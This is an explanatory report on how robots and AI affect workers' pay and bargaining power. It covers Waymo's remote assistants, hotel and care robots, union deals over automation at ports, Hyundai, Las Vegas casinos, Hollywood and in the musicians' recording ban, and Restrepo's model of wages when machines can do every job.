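Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had 3,000 cars in February 2026. Each week they drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). By August the company had nearly 4,000 cars (Small, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, 2026), and in November Fortune reported that it was giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In Waymo's own analysis of 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

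The February figures also give a rare measure of the human work that remains. About 70 "remote assistants" were on duty at any time. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week. A taxi driver averaging 20 miles an hour would cover 800 miles in a 40-hour week, so Waymo's four million miles a week would take about 5,000 drivers. On those assumptions, there is one remote assistant for every 17 drivers the same miles would require.

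The true ratio is lower, because the company also needs people to clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, describes depot workers who clean up after passengers who behave worse with no driver watching. People outside the company also do some of the work. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the industry.

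When a Waymo car's software is uncertain what to do, it sends a question to a remote assistant and can accept or reject the answer. The assistant does not steer the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US senator Edward J. Markey, reports what seven driverless-vehicle companies told his staff about these workers. All seven use remote assistants, and Tesla's can drive a car from a distance at up to 10 miles an hour. Every company refused to disclose how often the assistants step in, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars need less help as the fleets grow.

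The cars also still fail in some situations. After a fireworks show in San Francisco on 4 July, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and delayed some people for more than three hours, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks, according to Small. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide.

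Evidence on drivers' pay is thin. Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that drivers in Atlanta have complained of lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo arrived there in June 2025. Their union has no hard data, only screenshots of earnings that drivers share in a group chat. Waymo's cars drove 5.4 million miles in Atlanta over about 61 weeks, roughly as many as 110 full-time drivers would have. That seems too little to depress pay across a large city, although the fleet may now be much bigger than its average over that period, and it may concentrate on the best-paying areas. Because passengers book these cars through Uber's app, Uber may now have a car to send when a driver turns down a poor fare, which strengthens its bargaining position even if drivers' losses so far are slight.

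### Cleaning and hospitality

By 2024 hotels, restaurants, resorts and healthcare sites worldwide had deployed more than 20,000 service robots, according to EHL, a Swiss hospitality school. Typical models deliver items between floors or clean and disinfect surfaces. Bedrooms are harder for robots to handle because bedding is heavy and changes shape as it moves, according to Hotelschool The Hague's *When will humanoid robots start cleaning my hotel room*. A large duvet can also be 2.5 metres wide, which the paper says is more than any humanoid robot can span. A hotel also needs the robot to work about as fast as a housekeeper.

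Developers are trying to close the gap by recording the people who do the work. YYForce, a Singaporean company, plans to record housekeepers at a Novotel to train future humanoid robots, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Robots humanoïdes au Novotel Singapore on Stevens* (2026). At a Lotte hotel in South Korea, the start-up RLWRLD records details such as joint angles and the force a hand applies. Fortune's *This South Korean hotel worker is training a robot* (2026) describes a demonstration there in which a robot guided by engineers put cups away at a minibar and knocked over a dish. Staff who agree to such recordings have more bargaining power before they are recorded than afterwards, because the company keeps the data.

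The most ambitious project is a hotel that Pudu Robotics plans in Shenzhen, where robots would do virtually every operational job, including check-in, cleaning and luggage. Mira and Naomi (2026) report in *China Plans First Fully Robot-Operated Hotel Powered by AI and Robotics* that a public pilot is planned for late 2026 and the opening for 2027.

Humanoid cleaners are already on sale to households. A service in San Francisco is betting that they can cope with cluttered homes, as Frandino (2026) reports in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, and Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives a price of €26 an hour. That price is for an hour of the robot's time. To compare it with a cleaner's wage, divide it by the robot's speed relative to a person:

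cost of one human hour's work = price per robot hour ÷ relative speed.

A robot that worked at a third of a person's speed would cost €78 for what a cleaner does in an hour. That price might also include a human operator. Fortune (2025) noted that Neo, a home robot made by 1X, did none of its chores autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it. For harder jobs, such as cleaning a bathroom, an employee in a virtual-reality headset takes control of the robot. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* leaves remotely controlled and scripted robots, which together make up most of the industrial robots in use, out of its 2026 assessment because they do not act autonomously.

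BCG's *AI-First Hotels* cites a trade association's finding that 65% of North American hotels were short of staff in 2025, and reports that labour costs rose 11.2% in a year. The association represents employers, so it has reason to stress shortages, but neither figure is what one would expect if robots were pushing pay down. Software may affect hotel jobs sooner than robots do. The Ritz-Carlton in San Francisco uses an AI system to match room cleaning to check-outs, and it gets rooms ready 20% faster. If the system saves cleaners' hours and not just waiting time, the hotel needs four cleaners where it used to need five.

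### Personal care

Personal care means helping people to wash, dress, eat and move about. The United States had about 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in 2024, with median pay of about $17 an hour, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that their number would grow 17% over the following decade. The low pay gives these jobs some protection from automation, because a care robot would have to be very cheap to undercut an aide. It would also have to be safe enough to lift a frail person out of a bath.

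The machines now in use mostly help carers. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied nursing homes in Japan. Some regions subsidised robots more than others, which let them separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes. They reported in 2021 that homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff, but the monthly pay of regular nurses fell. The economists think this is because the work became lighter. Another possible explanation is that employers no longer had to pay as much to stop nurses leaving.

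McGurk and Khachaturov expect people to keep paying for human care because part of what they buy is a relationship with someone who has chosen to attend to them. They acknowledge that people also form emotional bonds with chatbots such as Replika, and think their argument is weaker for companionship than for professional care. Women, migrants and low-paid workers do most care work, and even where customers prefer a person, an agency could charge families more for a human carer without paying the carer more.

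### What makes a worker hard to replace

Four features keep people in these jobs, but they protect workers' pay much less evenly than their jobs, because an employer can replace a worker with another person as well as with a machine.

Physical dexterity in unfamiliar places is the ability to handle objects of unpredictable shape and weight in a room one has never seen. Robots lack it, and most healthy adults have it. It therefore keeps robots out of a hotel bedroom without giving the housekeeper much of a hold over the hotel. (The economist Pascual Restrepo expects hospitality to stay human for another reason, that the computing power needed to replace it would be worth more elsewhere, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*.)

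Legal responsibility means that a court or regulator can hold a particular person to account when the work goes wrong. McGurk and Khachaturov give doctors, lawyers and licensed engineers as examples, and argue that the law, not the quality of the machine's output, reserves a minimum amount of this work for humans. But the law can let a company take over the responsibility. In one case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. If the company alone answers for such an error, the law protects the assistant's job from automation less than it protects an ordinary taxi driver's.

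Licensing allows only people with a certificate to do a job, so it keeps out other people as well as machines. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work abroad and need only a local driving licence. Markey's staff argue that anyone guiding cars on American roads should generally hold a US licence. Their reason is safety, but such a rule would also shrink the pool of people who could do the job and improve the position of assistants in the United States.

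Some customers will pay more for a person's work or refuse the machine's version. The direct evidence for this comes mostly from art and handmade goods. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction experiments in which people offered less for artwork they believed involved AI, and even a little AI involvement lowered the price sharply. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a taxi ride or a call about a phone bill. McGurk and Khachaturov also doubt that a market for certified human work would be large enough to support everyone whose ordinary work had lost its value.

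### When a few workers can stop the whole system

Partial automation can strengthen the bargaining position of the workers who remain. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall used plasterers to explain how a small group can win large pay rises. Builders cannot finish a house without plasterers, whose pay is such a small part of the cost that a large rise hardly changes the price of the house.

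The wage formula gives the same result. Suppose a railway line takes £400,000 a day in fares and cannot run without its 400 drivers, whose outside option is £150 a day. Each driver's share of the fares is £1,000. The operator has to pay for its trains and track whether or not they run, so a strike puts all the fares at risk. With b = 0.1, the daily wage is

150 + 0.1 × (1,000 − 150) = £235.

The operator then automates the driving and keeps 200 attendants. No train may leave without an attendant. Fares per worker double to £2,000 and the wage rises to 150 + 0.1 × (2,000 − 150) = £335. The operator halves its staff, but its wage bill falls by only 29%. Total worker rent rises slightly, from £34,000 a day to £37,000, and half as many people share it.

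According to the 2015 study *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, which used data from 23 metro lines, trains that can run with no staff on board could reduce staff numbers by 30–70%, but the amount saved on wages depended on whether the remaining staff were paid more.

London's Docklands Light Railway has no drivers, but an attendant on each train closes the doors. In 2025, 413 of the RMT union's 624 members at the operator voted to strike over pay and conditions, according to RMT London Calling's *Docklands Light Railway*. Transport for London warned that no trains would run on either strike day, as Greenwich Wire's *DLR strikes coming next week as Tube staff also walk out* (2025) reported. During a two-day pay strike in November 2023, the railway ran a very limited service, according to the BBC's *DLR*. After that strike and further talks, the operator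 added a minimum of £2,000 to its offer of a 5% rise, which improved the offer for anyone earning less than £40,000.

During a strike in Paris on 18 September 2025, by contrast, metro traffic largely stopped outside rush hour except on the three driverless lines, TribLive reported. The operator had expected those lines (1, 4 and 14) to run normally and the other 13 to run only at rush hour, according to Sortiraparis' *Strike on September 18, 2025* (2025). Driverless trains can leave with no staff on board, but they still need people in a control room, and enough of those people must have come to work. The operator had converted lines 1 and 4 from trains with drivers during the previous 15 years, so the London attendants' advantage depends partly on nobody paying for a similar conversion there.

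Community of Metros, a group that compares metro systems, has found that some operators keep staff on trains that could run without them. Attendants on these trains may be useful to passengers, but they cannot stop the service by not coming to work.

Waymo's remote assistants look at first like the London attendants. In February, each hour of their work supported about 34 rides, while an hour of a taxi driver's work supports perhaps two. When a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the assistants fell behind. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and the company paused its service, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A strike could presumably cause the same backlog.

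Yet the assistants probably have much less power than the attendants. Half of them are abroad, so a strike in one country would leave the others at work. The job requires a driving licence, a clean record and good eyesight, which many people have. Waymo also responded to the power cut by reprogramming its cars to cross intersections with less delay when the traffic lights are out, which makes the assistants less necessary. The depot cleaners are in an even weaker position. The taxis can't run for long without them, but the company could replace them with almost anyone.

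### When displaced workers crowd into other jobs

Most people who lose work to a machine do not become one of the few workers it depends on. Revelio Labs followed former call-centre workers in middle-income countries and found that only 10.8% of those who moved went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay rose by 7–13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

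Their arrival can also lower the pay of people who were already there, as with the cleaners at the old inn. Suppose a city has 4,000 office workers on $25 an hour, and 200 former call-centre agents, who used to earn $27, join them, increasing the number of workers by 5%. If pay falls by 0.3% for each 1% increase in workers, which is an assumption for this example, everyone ends up on about $24.62. The former agents together lose about $475 an hour. The original office workers together lose $1,500 an hour, which their employers gain without having automated anything. Revelio Labs' data cover only the people who moved, so they don't show whether workers already in those jobs have lost pay.

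Workers can crowd into an occupation only if they already have the skills or can learn them quickly. The AI boom has raised demand for builders on data-centre projects, who earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than builders elsewhere, according to figures from the hiring platform Skillit cited by Lichtenberg. Call-centre agents would need years of training to become electricians, and many live in countries where nobody is building data centres on a similar scale.

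## What workers have won by bargaining over automation

An employer that still needs its workers may have to bargain with them over machines as well as pay. Unions have used strikes and strike deadlines to win bans on machines, limits on how employers use them, a share of the money they bring in, and notice and severance for the workers they replace. The best-documented cases come from ports, casinos, studios and a car maker.

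### Bans and vetoes

Employers at the container ports on the US East and Gulf coasts have accepted a ban on full automation. The dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association, feared the spread of cranes that move containers part of the way without an operator. In October 2024 its members struck for three days. Shippers had few other ways to bring goods into that half of the country, and the employers agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. The dockworkers returned to work but could strike again if the dispute over automation was not settled by a deadline in January 2025.

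The two sides reached a deal about a week before that deadline. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers still cannot install equipment "devoid of human interaction". Any new technology needs the union's agreement, and disputes go to arbitration. Employers also promised one extra job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in place. That recovers only part of the lost work, because one person watching video feeds can now run several cranes. In New Jersey the extra jobs are in maintenance. Members approved the contract with nearly 99% in favour, according to Fortune (2025). The Port of Virginia still planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes.

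The union will have to win the ban on fully automated terminals again when its contract expires in 2030. The previous contract, which ran to September 2024, already included the ban (S&P Global, 2023). The *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) from USMX, the employers' alliance, keeps the old terms in force until 30 September 2030 except where it changes them. Employers already have the technology to automate, since driverless trucks and cranes work at a terminal in Long Beach, California, where a different union represents the dockworkers.

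Workers at Hyundai Motor in South Korea asked for a stronger veto and did not get it. The company plans to put Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, on its assembly lines. In January 2026 the union warned that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement (*Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*, The Korea Times, 2026). In the pay talks that followed, the union demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions. More than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted in favour of a strike (Lee, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026).

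Hyundai Motor's union members struck for 60 hours over the summer. The company lost about 55,200 vehicles in output and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales, or roughly $41,000 per union member, according to industry estimates in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The company raised pay, added bonuses and shares, and promised to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028. It also promised to share information about new projects, and the union accepted that robots and AI were essential to the company's survival.

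The new hires amount to about 1.3% of the union's membership, and the reported terms include neither a veto nor a guarantee of existing jobs. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) reports an interpretation in which the union traded the pace of automation for job security. A simpler reading is that the strikes mostly won money. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the main disputes, and does not mention robots. Only 61.55% of voters supported the deal. The first Atlas robots are due in 2028 at a plant in the US state of Georgia, where a strike by the Korean union would not stop production.

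### Notice and severance

The closest real case to the compensation clause in the hotel example is in Las Vegas, where the Culinary Workers Union represents hotel and casino staff. The union set a strike deadline for November 2023, a week before a Formula One race that the hotels had spent months preparing for. The contracts it won included severance of $2,000 for each year of service when technology eliminates a job, and a chance to move to another job in the company. The union had already won advance notice of new technology in 2018. Notice and severance leave the employer to decide whether to automate.

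A housekeeper with ten years' service would receive $20,000 in severance. If a robot replaced 2,000 hours of work a year and the hotel spread the payment over five years, severance would add $2 an hour to the robot's cost, raising it from $24 to $26. Under the wage formula, a housekeeper who kept her job would then earn $21 an hour instead of $20, so the severance clause can help even workers who never collect severance.

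The protection is weakest for new staff. For a housekeeper with one year's service, severance adds only 20 cents an hour to the cost of the robot, so a hotel has a financial reason to replace its newest workers first. A robot costing $13 an hour would replace the experienced housekeeper too, because severance would raise its cost to only $15, still less than her $16 outside option. She would leave with $20,000, a little over seven months' pay at $16 an hour for 40 hours a week, and no claim on the income the robot later produced.

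### A say in how employers use the machine

Hollywood's unions bargained over particular uses of AI. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118, stopping most American film and television production. Tech Policy Press' *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI* reports that the actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves, and the writers won rules on what studios may do with AI and human-written material. For example, studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them when they are given AI-generated material.

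An actor's right of consent covers only that actor's own likeness, so it gives no protection against a synthetic performer who resembles nobody. For those performers, the studios promised to notify the union and bargain with it, which is a much weaker commitment. The actors' agreement came up for renewal in 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* described AI as likely to be a key issue in the talks. It is hard to tell how well the 2023 terms protected jobs, because studios also cut production for other reasons.

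Such clauses also exist outside Hollywood. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* points to contracts that limit AI surveillance or protect members against displacement.

The law gives some workers a say in automation without a strike. An American employer must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, including at least the effects of a new machine on members' jobs, but it doesn't have to agree to anything. American workers without a union have no comparable right to negotiate over a machine. A German employer needs the agreement of the works council, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. German works councils can also negotiate compensation when a major restructuring eliminates jobs.

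### A share of what the machine earns

In the 1940s American musicians won a share of record sales. Radio stations, jukeboxes and cinemas had replaced many live performers with recordings. In 1940 the courts ruled that musicians could not stop a radio station from playing a record it had bought. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, could do little about the stations, so he turned to the record companies. From 1 August 1942 he forbade members to make commercial recordings. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) cites a magazine report from that day in which Petrillo blamed recording for ruining the jobs of 60% of members.

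Petrillo argued that musicians were unusual in having to make the machine that replaced them. This also gave them leverage. A hotel can clean rooms with robots after its housekeepers leave, but record companies needed a steady supply of new music, and most professional musicians belonged to the union. The union had about 136,000 members, according to History News Network's *When Musicians Went on Strike*.

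The companies had prepared by stockpiling recordings, and they tried recording in Cuba and Mexico. The small labels ran short of recordings first. Decca settled in September 1943, agreeing to pay 2.5% of its gross sales into a union fund, according to Music Performance Trust Fund (2022). Companies that had signed could release new records and began taking customers from those that had not. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. Their parent companies owned radio networks and feared that broadcasters would have to pay next. Meanwhile, Petrillo had ignored an order from the National War Labor Board to return to work and refused a personal appeal from President Roosevelt.

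The fund hired musicians to give free public concerts. Mars reports that it collected about $4.5 million in its first few years and paid wages to 45,000 musicians, an average of $100 each. That was a small sum for people who had lost regular work. But the fund grew, and History News Network describes it as the country's largest employer of musicians for decades.

Containers began to replace the handling of individual sacks and crates in the 1950s. Under a deal first negotiated in 1960, East Coast employers pay dockworkers a "container royalty" based on the weight of container cargo, so the payments do not fall when a crane needs fewer people. Employers later set a tonnage limit and kept half the royalties due on cargo above it, but the 2025 contract restored full royalties on the entire tonnage. Labor Notes estimates that this could bring each worker at the busiest ports tens of thousands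 of dollars more a year.

For decades, a separate dockworkers' union on the West Coast had work rules that restricted the use of machinery by limiting the weight of each load and setting the number of people in a gang. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers remove many of these rules in return for paying about $29 million into a fund over five and a half years. The fund supported early retirement and guaranteed earnings for established dockworkers.

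The union made a similar exchange in a contract that ran to 2008. Employers gained more freedom to modernise and promised to raise the annual pension after 35 years' work from $39,900 to $63,000, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. A pension provides income to a worker whose job has disappeared, but not to a young person who would otherwise have taken that job.

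### How long the gains last

A ban on a machine costs the employer more as the machine improves. Suppose an hour of crane work costs a port $100 with a human operator. If a machine can do the same work for $90, a ban costs the port $10 an hour. If the machine's cost falls to $40, the ban costs $60 an hour, and the port has a reason to endure a much longer strike to end it. A royalty of $5 on the cargo moved in that hour stays the same, so the port keeps more of the saving as the machine gets cheaper. Employers should therefore resist a royalty less as technology improves.

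The musicians' case supports this reasoning. During the recording ban, a shortage of new records led radio stations to hire more live musicians, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund. The union then gave up the ban in return for the royalty, and recorded music kept replacing live performers. The ban may also have hastened the end of the big bands. Mars argues that singers filled the gap left by the lack of instrumental records, and that audiences stayed with them.

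The royalty lasted much longer, but the union had to defend it. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which made it illegal for employers to pay a union directly for work that nobody performed, and the musicians' fund had to close. The union won a replacement through a second recording ban, which lasted 11 months in 1948. The new fund was an independent trust that the union and the industry supervised together. The contract alone had not protected the royalty, because Congress could change the law and the record companies had no reason to offer a substitute without another strike.

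The trust received more than $20 million a year in the early 1980s, when album sales were high. By then the rate was far below Decca's original 2.5%, and The New York Sun's *Concert Fund Dries Up* gives it as 0.2% of revenue from records, tapes and compact discs. Negotiators made no provision for the trust when they renewed the contract in 2005, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Swan Song for Nonprofit with Expiring Business Model* (2011). The trust survived on a smaller scale and supported just over 2,000 free events in its 2018–19 financial year, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund's *Our Mission*.

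The musicians' claim was tied to one technology, so their share of compact disc sales was worth little once people streamed music. A stake in many companies, such as a public wealth fund might hold, would be less vulnerable to such a change.

Container royalties have held up better, partly because nothing has replaced the container. They have lasted for more than 60 years, while most of the dock jobs disappeared. The Port of New York had more than 30,000 registered dockworkers in the mid-1950s and now has only a few thousand. But the royalties go only to people who still work on the docks, so they are more like a bonus for the remaining workers than a replacement for lost wages.

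The royalties also depend on the dockworkers' ability to strike. Employers kept half of the royalties above the tonnage limit until the union won them back after a strike that stopped every major port on two coasts. If a fully automated terminal no longer needed dockworkers, employers could refuse to renew the royalties when the contract expired. These cases show that workers can keep a share of a machine's earnings after many jobs are lost, but they do not show that workers could keep it if all the jobs were lost.

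### Members and everyone else

Critics mainly object that bargaining protects people who already hold union jobs. A severance clause costs an employer nothing if the employer stops hiring instead of laying people off, as many call centres have done. Unions can sometimes bargain for newcomers too, as in the Hyundai deal, which includes 500 new hires, but those hires will join the same well-paid workforce.

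Shared royalties can also weaken members' interest in keeping jobs. If a port's royalties total $50 million a year, 5,000 dockworkers would receive $10,000 each, while 2,500 would receive $20,000. Members who feel sure of staying therefore gain when colleagues retire and the port does not replace them. The East Coast union has a similar incentive because, according to Labor Notes, it collects 10% of container royalties in dues but only 0.9% of ordinary pay. It receives as much from $20,000 of royalties as from about $222,000 of wages.

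The musicians' fund shared its money more widely, paying for concerts in schools, parks and hospitals across the country and hiring unemployed members as well as working ones. But musicians were the only workers who could benefit, and only because one union had organised so much of the trade before recording replaced it. The unions of dockworkers, actors, casino workers and car workers were also well established before the machines they bargained over arrived.

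Most service workers have no union. About one in ten American workers belongs to one, down from roughly a third in the 1950s (Hertel-Fernandez, *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, 2026). Nearly 90% of the workforce, or about 130 million people, have no union representation (Axios, *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). Membership is much more common in government, where about 32% of workers belonged to a union in 2024, compared with about 6% in private companies and under 2% in restaurants and bars. A teacher or bus driver on the public payroll is therefore far more likely than a waiter to be able to bargain over automation through a union.

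Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that people whom AI displaces will not be able to organise in time. Software developers and other office workers seldom think of themselves as labour, and may lose their jobs before they start to. He concludes that displaced workers should own part of the capital that replaces them. The argument is strongest where employers can introduce AI quickly and workers are scattered or easily replaced. It is weaker for workers such as hospital staff, whose work is being automated slowly and who still have time to form a union while their employer needs them.

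### Proposals from 2026

Several proposals would extend bargaining to people outside existing unions. The most ambitious is sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement sets terms for every employer in an industry. In the hotel example, if a union wins severance or a robot royalty from one hotel, that hotel's costs rise and a non-union rival can undercut its prices. If both hotels had to accept the same terms, neither would gain an advantage by avoiding the union. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough without such agreements.

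American states cannot simply introduce this system, because the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on private-sector bargaining, overrides state law on the subject. They can set up standards boards, in which representatives of workers, employers and the public set minimum terms for an industry (Center for Labor and a Just Economy, 2025). In July 2026 this Harvard centre published a model state law that could operate where the federal law does not apply, or more widely if the federal law stopped functioning (Center for Labor and a Just Economy, 2026). Federal judges have put most provisions of two related laws, in California and New York, on hold.

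In November, the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposed that Congress lift the federal restriction on bargaining with several employers at once when workers are bargaining over AI. The Economic Policy Institute supports the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form a union and increase penalties for employers that break labour law. Neither change would give workers leverage over an employer that could do without them. A standards board depends less on strikes, since the state enforces its decisions, but it needs continued political support.

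In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes that employers should have to tell staff how they use AI and consult them, or perhaps negotiate, before introducing it. Consultation alone would still let employers introduce AI without staff agreement. The think tank also proposes putting workers on company boards and using a levy to give every worker, including those who change jobs often, a digital allowance to spend on union membership, training or legal help.

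Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's proposal, "Solidarity Insurance", would let American unions and other worker organisations run unemployment insurance. Workers could choose a certified fund instead of the state's, and the state would give that fund money to cover their benefits. The fund would also help them retrain and find work. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

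In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, unions have long been closely tied to unemployment funds, and union membership is among the highest in the world. A similar system could put American unions in touch with workers they now rarely meet, including people who have just lost a job. Better benefits would also give people still in work more to fall back on outside their current jobs, whether or not they joined a union.

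The insurance would still depend on wages, because employers and workers would pay for it through payroll contributions, supplemented by federal subsidies. If automation shrank payrolls across the economy, contributions would fall while claims rose, and the government would have to cover a growing share of the benefits from other taxes.

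## Wages and ownership if machines could do every job

Dockworkers and musicians kept a share of what machines earned because employers still needed some of them. If machines could do every kind of paid work, employers would no longer need any group of workers. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) found that wages would then stay above zero and might even be higher than before, but almost all income would go to the owners of computing power.

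### How computing costs would set wages

Restrepo assumes that people have learned how to do every kind of work with computers, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing without end. Each kind of work takes a finite, though possibly very large, amount of computing power. Computers can control robots to do physical work, and the energy they use counts as part of the computing required. Restrepo also assumes that computing power can make up for a lack of human contact. If patients prefer a human therapist, a machine could compensate with a great deal of extra computing power, for example by knowing the patient perfectly and being available at any hour.

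Restrepo calls work that is essential to growth "bottleneck" work. The economy must keep doing more of it to keep growing, or the price of that work will rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Non-essential work, which he calls "supplementary", can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of academic economists as examples.

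Machines would eventually do at least some of every kind of essential work. Suppose an economy needs both food and deliveries, and uses computing power to produce the food while people make the deliveries. Food output keeps growing, but the number of deliveries is limited to what the available people can make. Each extra tonne of food then becomes less valuable and each extra delivery more valuable, until it becomes worthwhile to move some computing power into deliveries.

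Comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain when each specialises in what it does relatively best, would not necessarily protect people who specialised in deliveries. When a huge country trades with a tiny one, the tiny one cannot supply enough of either good, so the huge one has to make some of both. Likewise, people could go on delivering, but machines would deliver too.

Once machines make some of the deliveries, they set the courier's wage. Let one unit of computing power be the amount that does a courier's work, and suppose that a unit produces $30 worth of goods an hour wherever it runs. A firm that hires a courier frees one unit, which earns $30 elsewhere. If couriers earned $25, a rival could hire one, free the unit and make $5. No firm would pay $35, because a machine does the same work for $30. In general,

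wage = value of one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker.

At $30 per unit of computing power, a surgeon whose work took four units to replace would earn $120. A person who can do several jobs would earn most in the one that takes the most computing power to replace, so a courier who could also cut hair, which takes 1.5 units, would become a hairdresser and earn $45.

Wages stay above zero as long as computing power has other uses, because employing a courier frees the computing power that would otherwise do the job. The hotel and its cleaner bargain over pay, but nobody does in Restrepo's economy, where competition between employers raises the wage to the cost of the machine that could replace the worker. An employer with power over pay could keep the wage below that cost.

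Some non-essential work might stay entirely human, but it would not pay more than the cap. Suppose replacing a musician's live performance would take two units of computing power, or $60 an hour. If musicians charged $70, it would be profitable to move computing power into music. Live music would stay entirely human only while there were enough musicians to keep the price below the $60 cost of replacing them.

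The formula does not tie the wage to the cost of living. If new software halved the computing power needed for deliveries and changed nothing else, the courier's wage would fall to about $15. If software became twice as good at everything, half a unit of computing power would replace the courier, but each unit would be worth twice as much, so the wage would stay at $30 while owners' income doubled.

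### The labour share when people and machines add up

Before full automation, people and machines multiply each other's output, as a driver and a van do. Once machines can do all the essential work, their contributions simply add up:

output = value of one unit × (human units + machine units).

Human units are the computing power it would take to replace everyone who works. Dividing wages by output gives

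labour share = human units ÷ (human units + machine units).

(The share is somewhat lower if some non-essential work stays entirely human, since that work pays less than the cap.)

Suppose an economy has 60 workers and machines that do the work of 40 more. If each person's work, or the machine equivalent, is worth $30 an hour, output is $3,000 an hour and wages are $1,800, a labour share of 60%. If the owners add machines until they do the work of 940 people, output rises to $30,000 an hour. Wages are still $1,800, or $30 for each person, but the labour share falls to 6% and the owners' income rises from $1,200 an hour to $28,200.

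The formula also implies that a strike would cost the owners nothing once they had moved their machines to cover the gaps. If all 60 people stopped work, output would fall by $1,800 an hour, exactly what the owners would save in wages. This holds with 40 machine units as well as with 940. Workers therefore lose the power to hurt owners as soon as machines can do all the essential work, perhaps long before the labour share falls far. Restrepo's title refers to this change. He writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI economy nobody would miss them.

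Restrepo gives rough figures for how small the share could become. Computers worldwide can perform about 10²¹ operations a second. Estimates for one human brain run from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, or roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ for eight billion brains, so machines now supply at most about 0.001% of the total. Machine capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and about a thousandfold again since then. At the more recent pace, it would match all human brains in three or four decades, but the date is very uncertain because a program may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job. Under any of these estimates, people's share would be negligible at the long-run ceiling of 10⁵⁴ that Restrepo cites.

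### The assumptions that carry the result

The labour share goes to zero only if computing power keeps growing without limit. If machine units stopped at 240 in the example, it would settle at 20%. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, though the graphics chips that run AI kept improving for longer. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models, against 45-fold for more efficient hardware. They expect both sources to run into limits, after which more computing power would cost proportionally more money.

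Funding has been plentiful so far. Fortune reported in September 2026 that US net imports of the large computers used for AI were running at $450 billion a year, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. But if spending kept growing ninefold every three years, it would soon exceed everything the economy produces. If both chips and algorithms stopped improving, computing power could grow only as fast as the economy could pay for it.

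The premise that machines can do every job matters just as much. If machines could not do even one essential job, its pay would rise without limit as the rest of the economy grew, and the labour share could rise too. Thompson and colleagues give athletes as an example of workers whom no amount of computing could replace, since spectators care about human struggle and achievement. They do not think sport, which would be non-essential in Restrepo's terms, would preserve the labour share, because an economy could grow without end even if machines did only some kinds of work, as long as more of that work could make up for a fixed amount of everything else.

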